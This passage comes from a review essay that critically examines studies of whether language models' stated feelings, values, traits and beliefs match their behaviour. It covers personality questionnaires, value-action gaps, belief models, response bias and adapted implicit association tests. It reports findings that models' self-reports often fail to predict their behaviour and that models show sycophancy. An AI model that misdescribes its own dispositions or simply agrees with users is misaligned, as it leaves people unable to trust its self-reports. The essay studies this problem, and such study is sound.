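| Nemotron 3 Nano | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.15 | −0.39 |

The label increased both gaps for GPT and Llama. On some other scales Llama's gap shrank, because nearly all its answers became positive and left little room for a difference. The same thing happened with Claude, which gave almost identical answers for every persona on four of the six scales.

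Both personas received the same label, so something else must explain the gap. One possible explanation is a stereotype that links Black people with negative emotions, which is supported by the similar gap on headlines unrelated to race. But the gap could also reflect different beliefs, since a model might portray a Black persona as trusting fact-checkers less or expecting a false rumour to do more harm. The comparison is also between two characters, so it does not show a conflict within either one. Asking each persona how it feels, whether the headline is true and what its consequences will be would show whether the gap remains when the beliefs match.

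### Emotional prompts and factual answers

Feelings might also affect factual judgements. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) began each question with a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" The questions came from six standard tests covering mathematics, medicine, general reasoning, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations.

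Adding the sentence usually changed accuracy little. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, four models answered about 94% to 95% of the plain questions correctly. Across the 24 combinations of model and emotion, the change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 1.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.45. Rewording the problem itself had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 6.6 to 7.8 points in the "surprise" condition.

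Stronger language had little further effect. On medical questions, "I am extremely afraid" was not consistently worse than "I am afraid", and sentences written by people gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o. The results varied most on SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

The average effect can be near zero even when individual answers change, for example if an angry sentence makes three right answers wrong and three wrong answers right. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a small program, EmotionRL, to choose the emotion most likely to help with each question. On five of the tests, it matched or beat the average score from using the same emotion for every question. This suggests that the emotional sentences affect some answers in predictable ways. However, a program that chose among unemotional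 opening sentences might also have done well, so the benefit may not come from the emotion.

These results are good evidence that a user's emotional tone has little overall effect on a model's accuracy. They are weaker evidence on whether a model's feelings about something affect its beliefs about it, because the emotion was the user's and was mostly about the assistant or the task. Zhao and colleagues also varied only the prompt, so they could not tell whether it changed the model's emotion vectors. The questions also had definite answers, whereas the experiment in which a good mood made people like a new pen measured an evaluation. A model's evaluations may be easier to sway than its arithmetic.

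### Political positions and political tone

Among people, political disagreement and hostility tend to grow together. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) argue that ChatGPT weakened this link. They studied 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum.

To measure political position, they compared the phrases in each comment with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" counted as a Democratic phrase, for example, and "illegal immigrants" as a Republican one. Scores ran from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They measured tone with a toxicity score, which predicted what share of human raters would call the comment toxic, and a hostility score, which measured how close its words were in meaning to "hate".

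They then subtracted the change in these scores after 30 November 2021 from the change after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. By this measure, comments by liberal authors became 0.0030 more liberal and those by conservative authors 0.0026 more conservative. Hostility fell by about 0.004 in both groups. Toxicity fell by about 0.002, which was not significant at the 5% level.

These effects are small. The shifts in position are less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the fall in hostility is about a thirtieth. At least half of all comments score 0, so even a tiny shift moves a comment past many others. This is why Wang and colleagues can describe the shift in position as enough to move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

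The results for political position have a more serious problem, which appears when the two years are separated.

| Authors | Change after 30 November 2021 | Change after 30 November 2022 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Neither group's comments became noticeably more extreme after ChatGPT's launch. The estimated effect comes almost entirely from 2021, when both groups moved towards the centre.

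Regression to the mean could explain that movement. Wang and colleagues classified commenters as liberal or conservative by their comments between June and the start of December 2021, which includes the months just before the 2021 cut-off. Some commenters would have looked liberal only because they happened to use a few Democratic phrases in those months, and their later comments would have been closer to average. This would not happen around the 2022 cut-off, because the comments on both sides of it came after the classification. The method could therefore show polarisation even if ChatGPT had no effect. Regression to the mean should be strongest among people who rarely comment, since their classification depends on few comments. The estimated shift is largest in that group, at 0.0082 for less active liberals and 0.0022 for active ones. Wang and colleagues found no polarisation when they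 repeated the analysis with earlier launch dates, but this rules out the problem only if those tests overlapped with the classification period in the same way.

The fall in hostility is more credible, because the study did not classify authors by hostility. But it may not concern feelings towards political opponents, which is what "affective polarisation" usually means. The comments seem to have become slightly more polite to everyone, since conservatives' hostility fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals. Scores for anger, fear, sadness and surprise did not change notably.

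Even if both findings are right, they are only indirect evidence about language models. A person who uses ChatGPT to write a comment chooses the prompt, can edit the result and decides whether to post it. Wang and colleagues also could not observe who used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from signs such as long comments, predictable wording and the output of an AI-text detector. The detector gave the median comment only a 16.5% chance of being written by a human, although most of the comments predate ChatGPT.

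The two changes also occurred mainly in different people. Position shifted most among less active authors, whose writing showed more signs of ChatGPT. Hostility fell most among active authors, whose writing showed few such signs, and it fell even in comments classified as human-written. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments encouraged other people to be polite. That would be an effect on how people write to each other, and would not show a model holding a stronger position with a milder feeling.

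Their analysis of replies is more relevant to models. Replies classified as AI-assisted moved towards the position of whatever they were answering, even when it conflicted with the author's usual views. This is the pattern expected from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. If a model takes its political position from the conversation, a mismatch between its position and its tone in one reply is weak evidence about any lasting attitude.

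Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, studied emotions towards the US parties themselves. In their data, people and three older models (Mistral, Llama3 and Haiku) gave three associations for each of about 12,000 words, 100 times. They built one network of linked words for the human participants and one for each model. They then simulated activation spreading through each network from "democrat" and from "republican", and measured how much of it reached words that evoke each of eight emotions.

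The human network linked anger, disgust, fear and sadness more closely to Republicans, and trust more closely to Democrats. Llama3 had the opposite pattern on all eight emotions. Mistral linked all eight more closely to Republicans, although not all the differences were significant. Haiku was closest to neutral but, like the other two models, linked trust more closely to Republicans.

This does not establish a conflict between feelings and positions. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT's answers favoured Democratic positions, but Abramski and colleagues tested three other models and did not ask them about policy. An association also need not be a feeling towards the party. A network that linked "republican" to "war" would count as linking Republicans to fear, whether the model expressed fear of Republicans or only associated them with defence policy.

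The results also depend on how the researchers adjusted for some words having more connections than others. With another common method, all eight emotions pointed towards the same party within each network, even opposites such as joy and sadness. Abramski and colleagues rejected that method because, in the theory of emotion they used, opposite emotions should point towards different parties. Their results therefore cannot count as independent evidence that opposite emotions do so.

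### Has anyone tested all three components together?

None of these studies measured a model's feelings, beliefs and behaviour towards the same things. Breckler's snake study did so for people, and compared a one-factor account with a three-factor account. A brief search found no study that does both for language models, though one may exist.

Some studies come close to testing whether feelings, beliefs and behaviour are separable in a model's attitudes. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert define attitudes by these three components, but their peer-pressure experiment does not establish how many factors underlie a model's answers. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) examines the internal representation of a personality trait, the situation, and behaviour in social tasks. Unlike an attitude, a trait such as extraversion is not an evaluation of a particular thing, and the design does not separate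 feeling from belief.

A full test would need at least two measures of each component. Suppose each measure correlates at 0.8 with what it measures. If there is only one underlying attitude, any two measures should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If there are three components that correlate at 0.6 with each other, two measures of feeling should still correlate at 0.64, but a measure of feeling and a measure of belief should correlate at only 0.64 × 0.6, or about 0.38. The measures would also have to differ in method, as in Breckler's study, and at least one measure of behaviour would have to come from what the model does in a task.

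## Do models act on the values, traits and beliefs they report?

Researchers have done much more work on whether models behave as they say they do, a narrower question that leaves out feelings. Most of these studies concern traits (such as agreeableness) or values (general goals such as loyalty or security) rather than attitudes to particular things. The results are still relevant to attitudes because researchers usually measure all three by asking the model.

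### Personality questionnaires

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models two questionnaires written for people. One measures the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad cards lost them. In a test of sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion and could change their answer. Other tasks measured stereotyping and how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy. The predictions came from earlier research on people, for example that extraverts should take more risks.

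About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction seen in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Among all associations, significant or not, 82% matched the human direction for Qwen3 235B, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only Qwen's figure was clearly above chance.

These correlations are weaker evidence of a gap than they seem. To get enough data on each model, Han and colleagues repeated every questionnaire and task 27 times, varying the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and the randomness of its output. If a model is always agreeable and always sycophantic, its scores will differ between runs only because of noise, so they would not correlate even if its agreeableness makes it more sycophantic than other models. They also pooled the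 models, which brings in the differences between them, and still found few consistent associations, but 12 models are a small sample for detecting patterns across models.

Their persona experiment avoids this problem by changing the trait deliberately. They told the models to be agreeable, then tested how well reported agreeableness and sycophancy each predicted whether a model had received that instruction. A rise of one standard deviation in reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had been given the instruction by about 52 (coefficient 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 1.03 (coefficient 0.03), which is no detectable effect. Likewise, a persona with strong self-control changed what the models reported about themselves but not how many cards they turned over.

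This is a simple dissociation, so the sycophancy task may have been too coarse to detect a change. The coefficient also varied with the persona's wording, from −0.05 to 0.32, but the contrast with self-reports is large under every wording.

The Big Five may be the wrong traits to ask about, since psychologists identified them by studying people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 questions about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each question 30 times. Their answers formed five reliable factors, or groups of questions whose scores rise and fall together. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five qualities.

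The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Four of the five correlations stay low after correction for unreliable ratings, so unreliability explains little of the weak agreement.

| Factor | Correlation of self-reports with human ratings | After correcting for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 |
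| Deference | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The result for guardedness is the most informative because the human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Verbosity looks like an exception, although with 25 models its confidence interval includes zero. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably more words (a correlation of 0.12).

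Contreras compared models with each other, so even a perfectly stable trait would have shown up. However, the replies came from only 20 prompts, and the self-reports did not agree with each other. Some questions described a scenario and offered four ways to respond. Models' scores on these had almost no correlation with their scores on direct questions about the same tendency (−0.07 on average). A model's answer to either kind of question may therefore depend more on the format than on any view it has of itself.

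*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched its measures of self-report and behaviour more closely by turning individual questionnaire statements into scenarios where models could act on them. Across 25 models and four traits, self-reports still often failed to predict which models showed more of a trait in their behaviour.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Values are closer to attitudes than traits are, because holding a value means considering something good. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested 56 values in 132 settings, each a combination of a country and a topic, such as health in Nigeria. For each pair of value and setting, they had a language model write one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, 14,784 actions in all. They then had seven models rate their agreement with each value and, in separate prompts,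 choose between the two actions.

Models' stated values conflicted with their choices in 14% of cases for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the other five models in between. The gap looks larger on Shen and colleagues' main measure, the F1 score. This score focuses on the minority of values that a model rejects, and equals 1 only if the model rejects the same values in both tasks. GPT-4o-mini scored best at 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18.

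Neither measure shows how often the models' statements and choices would match by chance, which matters because the models endorsed most of the values. A rough estimate from the published figures is that GPT-4o-mini's choices would have conflicted with its statements about 29% of the time if the two were unrelated, compared with the actual 15%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate is about 22%, compared with an actual rate of about 19%. GPT-4o-mini's choices therefore followed its stated values moderately, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's barely did.

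Some of the remaining conflicts may come from mislabelled actions. Annotators from relevant cultural backgrounds judged 88% of a sample of actions correct, so labelling errors could account for a good part of the 14% to 19% conflict rate. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group openly when it disagreed with them, which many people would say is compatible with loyalty.

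Mismatched questions are a bigger problem in *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025). The paper asked models whether they accepted 23 general propositions, then measured how often they followed the matching principle in specific cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between the two measures was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But one general question was whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the specific cases, the model played a character, such as "Peter", who had to choose between two women, so it was asked for a character's taste rather than a belief about people. In another example, a model that opposed gender stereotypes had to complete a sentence about a nurse with either "she" or "he". Because it had no neutral option, its answer is weak evidence of whether it follows its principle.

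Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much forced choices like this matter. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first by how 24 models compared them in the abstract and then by what the models chose in 3,000 dilemmas. With forced choices in both, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the model could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons, and the researchers excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

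A likely reason is that a model forced to choose between two values it ranks about equally gives an arbitrary answer, which predicts nothing. But the models also expressed few strong preferences. Every model gave a neutral answer to at least 48% of the abstract comparisons. When neutral answers were available in the dilemmas too, many models used them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. The gap between the values models report and the choices they make therefore seems to be small for strong preferences and large for weak ones, a difference that a single correlation hides.

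Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. The absence of the ranking from a model's context therefore does not fully explain its inconsistency, at least when the ranking has 16 values.

All these choices are hypothetical, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences over questions and over occupational tasks, so their choices were not arbitrary. However, this agreement does not show that any model chose as it had said it would.

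### Does reasoning close the gap?

Reasoning before answering might help a model detect and correct conflicts between its answer and its values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested this with VALDI, a method for comparing a model's stated values with its advice. The study used 4,941 situations in which someone asks for guidance. For each situation, the model indicated whether good advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten broad values, such as security and achievement. It then wrote one reply immediately and, separately, one after four steps of written reasoning. Another model judged which values each reply encouraged or discouraged.

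The table shows how well the replies matched the stated values in about 500 of the situations. Each score is an F1 averaged over the three possible answers, and random answers would score about 0.30.

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse for three models and slightly better for Gemini, and all four differences were statistically significant. To find out where the match failed, Rakshit and colleagues compared GPT-4o's reasoning with its replies. Values such as power, achievement and stimulation often came up in the reasoning but were missing from the advice, while security usually remained. The researchers suggest that post-training may favour socially acceptable values in the final text.

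A less troubling explanation is that models consider more than they mention when giving advice. Rakshit and colleagues scored a value as neutral when the reply left it out. A model might say that advice should encourage achievement, weigh achievement, and then write about something more urgent. This counted as a mismatch, even though the reply did not oppose achievement. The results are therefore good evidence that reasoning does not reliably make replies express more of the stated values, but weaker evidence that models act against those values.

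Rakshit and colleagues also tried to fix the mismatch between a model's stated values and its text with a system that compares the two and rewrites the text. Rewriting the finished reply worked better than correcting the reasoning. Part of this advantage comes from the design, because the same kind of automated judge guided the rewriting and scored the result.

### One belief behind many answers

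The results are very different for beliefs about facts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number could explain both what a model says about an uncertain fact and what it decides to do. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

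For each case, the model answered 16 separate prompts. Three required an estimate of how likely the fact was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. The other 13 required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these came in matched sets. For example, three prompts shared a cut-off of 1/3. One instructed the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 1/3. Another offered a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. The third prompt made a missed case twice as bad as an unnecessary test.

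Smolin and Wilder assumed that behind all 16 answers lies one latent variable, *z*, the model's degree of belief that the fact is true. They put it on the same scale as the stated probability, so that the stated figure equals *z* on average. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed that

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

where aⱼ = 1 means that the model says yes, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). The constant αⱼ sets how ready the model is to say yes, and βⱼ, which must be positive, sets how strongly the decision depends on the belief.

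Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient has the disease is 0.7. The odds are 0.7 / 0.3, and their logarithm is about 0.85. If α is −0.5 and β is 2, the right-hand side is −0.5 + 2 × 0.85, or about 1.19. This corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.19), or about 0.77, so the model would recommend screening about 77% of the time. It would recommend screening half the time when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at a belief of about 0.56. If α and β were both four times as large, that belief would still be about 0.56, but at a belief of 0.7 the model would recommend screening 99% of the time. The stronger models came closer to this second case, where the decision changes sharply around a threshold belief.

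To test the theory, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* for new cases from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, the single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking such a model how likely something is gives a good measure of the belief it acts on.

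They then allowed each case two latent variables instead of one. If a model's statements depended on one thing and its decisions on another, the second variable should have improved the predictions. It made almost no difference for any model in any domain. A more flexible curve relating belief to decision also made almost no difference.

The weaker models' failures were partly systematic. Their decisions still tended to rise with *z*, but the threshold depended on the wording, and they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. They behaved as if they had a degree of belief but could not accurately convert it into the action the instructions required. The strongest models largely did not show this effect.

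### Why these results need not conflict

In 12 of the 13 decisions, Smolin and Wilder's prompts specified what would justify saying yes, by giving the model a threshold, a bet or a set of costs. The model only had to judge the facts and apply the rule, without relying on values of its own. A model could do this perfectly and still recommend disloyal actions while claiming to value loyalty, because no rule in the prompt connects that claim to its recommendations.

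Another difference is that Smolin and Wilder compared many cases within one model, while Contreras compared many models. Stated probabilities and recommendations agree more easily across cases than across models, because any competent model will both state higher probabilities and recommend more screening for an elderly patient with diabetes than for a healthy young one.

A stricter test would hold the patient fixed. Smolin and Wilder came close to this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about the same case several times, then asked for probabilities and decisions after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning the model had written. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. So statements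 and decisions seem to reflect a shared belief, beyond what the facts of the case explain, but part of that belief forms during the conversation.

This may explain some of the gap in the personality studies, where the questionnaire and the task usually took place in separate conversations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the group that wrote *The Personality Illusion*, varied whether the two took place in the same conversation. Besides the Big Five, the researchers also asked 11 models about the exact behaviour in the task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game. This applies Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility to models.

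When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific answers correlated with behaviour at 0.22 for the card game, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty. The average of 0.40 is similar to the correlation between intentions and behaviour in people. The Big Five scores correlated with behaviour on the same tasks at no more than 0.07. Average correlations for individual models ranged from 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what its answers suggested.

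When models reported and acted in separate conversations, the link between their self-reports and behaviour remained for honesty but broke down for sycophancy. A model in a new conversation cannot see its earlier answers, so some of the agreement within a single conversation must come from the model following what it has just written. Kocielnik and colleagues also found that asking a model to evaluate a way of behaving tended to make it behave that way. Giving the model a persona made its self-reports more stable across conversations but did not make its behaviour match them.

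Specific questions therefore help, but they do not guarantee that a model's self-reports will match its behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* found that self-reports were a poor guide to behaviour even in closely matched scenarios. The results from separate conversations are the relevant ones for predicting how a model will behave in use, because users rarely begin by asking a model to describe itself.

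### Are the questionnaires at fault?

All of this assumes that questionnaires measure a model's traits. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) argue in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that they mostly measure how the model uses the answer scale. If they are right, the failure of trait scores to predict behaviour does not show that models act against their traits, because the questionnaires did not measure those traits.

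Their argument relies on pairs of questions with opposite meanings. On a five-point scale, an anxious person might give 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". A model that tends to pick high numbers might give 4 to both. Meyer and colleagues represent each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale (here 3), θ is the trait and *b* is the response bias. The sign *k* is +1 for questions where a high answer indicates more of the trait and −1 for questions where it indicates less. Half the difference between the two answers, added to the midpoint, estimates the trait, and the average of the two answers minus the midpoint estimates the bias. The anxious person has a trait score of 3 + (4 − 2) / 2 = 4 and a bias of 0. The model has a trait score of 3, exactly in the middle, and a bias of 1. A questionnaire with only the first question would have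 given both of them the same score for anxiety.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-question personality test to 56 models and compared their answters with those of 20,993 people. People who gave higher answers to the neuroticism questions tended to give lower answers to the reversed ones (correlation −0.82), but models tended to give high answers to both sets or low answers to both (+0.68). The share of variation due to bias toward high or low answers is (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the correlation. This gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of the differences between models.

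The same problem affected behavioural tasks. In a choice between lotteries, for example, a model may keep picking option B whether or not B is the risky one. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, how consistent the models' answers appeared depended almost entirely on how many items were reversed (a correlation of −0.95). The answers looked highly reliable when few items were reversed, but reliability fell to around zero when half were. Bad measurement of either self-reports or behaviour could therefore produce a gap between them.

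A habit of choosing high numbers is a serious problem for any study that compares models' personality scores, but it cannot explain the whole gap between what models report and how they behave. In Han and colleagues' experiment, an agreeable persona showed up mainly in reported agreeableness, and a self-controlled persona mainly in reported conscientiousness and self-regulation. That habit would not produce this pattern. The models were responding to the content of the questions, and their behaviour still did not follow their answers.

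Contreras's results are also hard to dismiss in this way. In the final questionnaire, scores from ordinary and reversed questions about the same factor differed by at most 0.22 points on a five-point scale. Boldness and verbosity had too few reversed questions for a proper check, but guardedness, where self-reports failed most clearly, had enough.

The objection is also weaker for the strongest models. In Meyer and colleagues' data, the average size of the bias was 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for open ones and 0.09 for the average person, on a scale where 1 is close to the maximum. Mahajan and colleagues also found that when models could decline to rank two values, the stated rankings of more capable models better matched their choices (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). Yet Contreras tested strong models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found almost no relationship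 between reported traits and behaviour for most traits. Better models seem to answer questionnaires more sensibly, but they may not describe themselves more accurately.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that some models' attitudes to risk were consistent across tasks, which suggests that these models have some stable dispositions. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through wind and obstacles, assigned patients a level of urgency and invested money in a volatile market. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded how cautiously they acted. A model counted as more risk-taking if it acted more boldly at the same level of reported danger.

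Five of the six models fell in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. If the rankings were random, the chance of five given models falling in the same order in all three tasks would be 1 in 14,400, so leaving out one model after seeing the results, though questionable, does not explain the finding. But the models' ranking by how sharply they adjusted to greater danger changed from task to task.

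This is evidence of a consistent difference between models, but Sun and colleagues did not ask the models to describe their own attitude to risk, so it does not show that self-reports predict behaviour. The difference may also reflect the same kind of response bias that Meyer and colleagues describe. Suppose two models act identically, but one habitually rates danger at 60 where the other rates it at 40. The first will appear bolder in every task where it has that habit, because it takes the same action at a higher reported danger. Ranking the models by what they did in identical conditions, without using their danger ratings, would show whether they differ in their attitude to risk or only in how they rate danger.

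## Do implicit and explicit attitudes differ in models?

Psychologists call a person's considered evaluation of something an explicit attitude and their automatic evaluation an implicit attitude, and the two can differ. Several studies report a similar gap in language models, which reject stereotypes when asked about them but reproduce them in word-association tasks. If models have both kinds of attitude, direct questions may reveal only the explicit one.

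### Two theories of implicit attitudes

In 2000, Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler proposed that a person can hold two attitudes to the same thing. When people change their minds, the new attitude may override the old one without erasing it. For example, a man who grew up disliking dogs may later decide that he likes them. On this theory, his old dislike remains as an implicit attitude that comes to mind automatically, and he expresses his new, explicit liking only if he has the mental capacity to retrieve it. Studies that measured only explicit attitudes may therefore have exaggerated how easily people's attitudes change.

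Gawronski and Bodenhausen's associative-propositional model, published in 2006, has two processes but only one store of memories. The associative process links things that occur together, however they are related. In the propositional process, a person considers how the things are related and whether that relation is true. An automatic reaction becomes an explicit judgement only if the person accepts it as true. *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model* (2018) gives the example of aspirin. Someone who often hears that aspirin relieves headaches may come to link it with headaches, which makes their spontaneous reaction to it more negative. They still judge aspirin to be good because they know it relieves headaches.

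This theory connects implicit attitudes to feelings. *Unravelling Processes Underlying Evaluation*, another paper on the theory, treats associative processes as the basis of simple affective reactions and propositional reasoning as a check on evaluations and beliefs.

There is some evidence that people's implicit and explicit attitudes come from two different processes. In *Of Two Minds* (2006), participants read about a person's behaviour and also saw positive or negative primes, too briefly to notice them. Their explicit attitudes followed the descriptions, while their implicit attitudes followed the primes. Psychologists still disagree about how to explain such double dissociations. *Attitudes beyond associations* argues that even implicit evaluations depend on propositions, which specify how things are related and can be true or false.

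### The Implicit Association Test

The best-known measure of implicit attitudes is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which infers associations from how fast people sort words. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) used it to study attitudes toward Straattaal, a Dutch street language with many words from migrants' languages. Participants pressed one of two keys to sort Straattaal words such as "doekoe" (money), their Standard Dutch equivalents, and names such as Mohamed and Martijn. The test had seven blocks of 48 trials, and the researchers varied which key arrangement participants started with.

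| Block | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (practice) | Straattaal | Standard Dutch |
| 2 (practice) | No migration background | Migration background |
| 3 and 4 | Straattaal, or no migration background | Standard Dutch, or migration background |
| 5 (practice) | Migration background | No migration background |
| 6 and 7 | Straattaal, or migration background | Standard Dutch, or no migration background |

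Someone who associates Straattaal with migrants should find blocks 6 and 7 easier, because the associated categories share a key. The score, *D*, is roughly the difference in average response time between the two arrangements, divided by the standard deviation of the response times. If a person averages 900 milliseconds in blocks 3 and 4 and 700 in blocks 6 and 7, with a standard deviation of 250, *D* is 200 / 250, or 0.8. Scores can range from −2 to 2. Each mistake adds a 600-millisecond penalty.

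*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) explains that IAT scores correlate only weakly with what people say about their attitudes, and that psychologists disagree about what the test measures. They traditionally took it to reveal attitudes that people are unwilling or unable to express. On a newer view, it shows which ideas people have repeatedly encountered together. Someone who reads many news stories linking a group to crime might sort words faster when the group is paired with crime, without disliking the group or believing the stereotype. Simple programs that learn word meanings from which words occur together support this view, because they show associations much like those in human IAT data.

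Language models also learn from text, so a stereotyped association in a model is not necessarily an evaluation, as with the word networks for the two US parties.

### A word-association test for models

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to language models by measuring choices instead of response times. In one prompt, the model receives a shuffled list of words, half about family (such as "wedding") and half about work (such as "office"), and must write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of family words paired with Julia, plus the share of work words paired with Ben, minus 1. A model that gives Julia three of seven family words and Ben six of seven work words scores 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. A fully stereotyped list scores 1, and an even split scores 0.

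Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found bias on 19. GPT-4 had done well on direct tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. Yet in one word-association response, it paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black".

The associations also predicted decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of two people, then chose, for example, which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Each one-point rise in its association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so some of this link may come from the model following what it had just written, as in the studies of self-reports and behaviour.

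The implicit and explicit tests differ in format as well as directness. The word task forces a choice between two groups, while a direct question often lets the model decline to choose. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a yes-or-no decision about one person instead of a comparison between two, its decisions were less biased. Part of the apparent gap between implicit and explicit bias may therefore reflect the difference between comparing people and judging them one at a time.

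Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, tried to match the tests more closely. In the implicit test, a model completed a sentence such as "___ is good as ___ is bad" with two names from a list of ten, five from each of two groups. In the explicit test, which they call self-reflection, the model read a stereotyped version of the sentence that named the groups and rated its agreement on a five-point scale. The table averages the results for six models. Implicit scores show how often a model completed the sentence stereotypically, and explicit scores show how often it agreed with the stereotype.

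| Topic | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupations | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Gender and career or family | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Disability | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Age | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Gender and science or arts | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Race | 0.36 | 0.01 |

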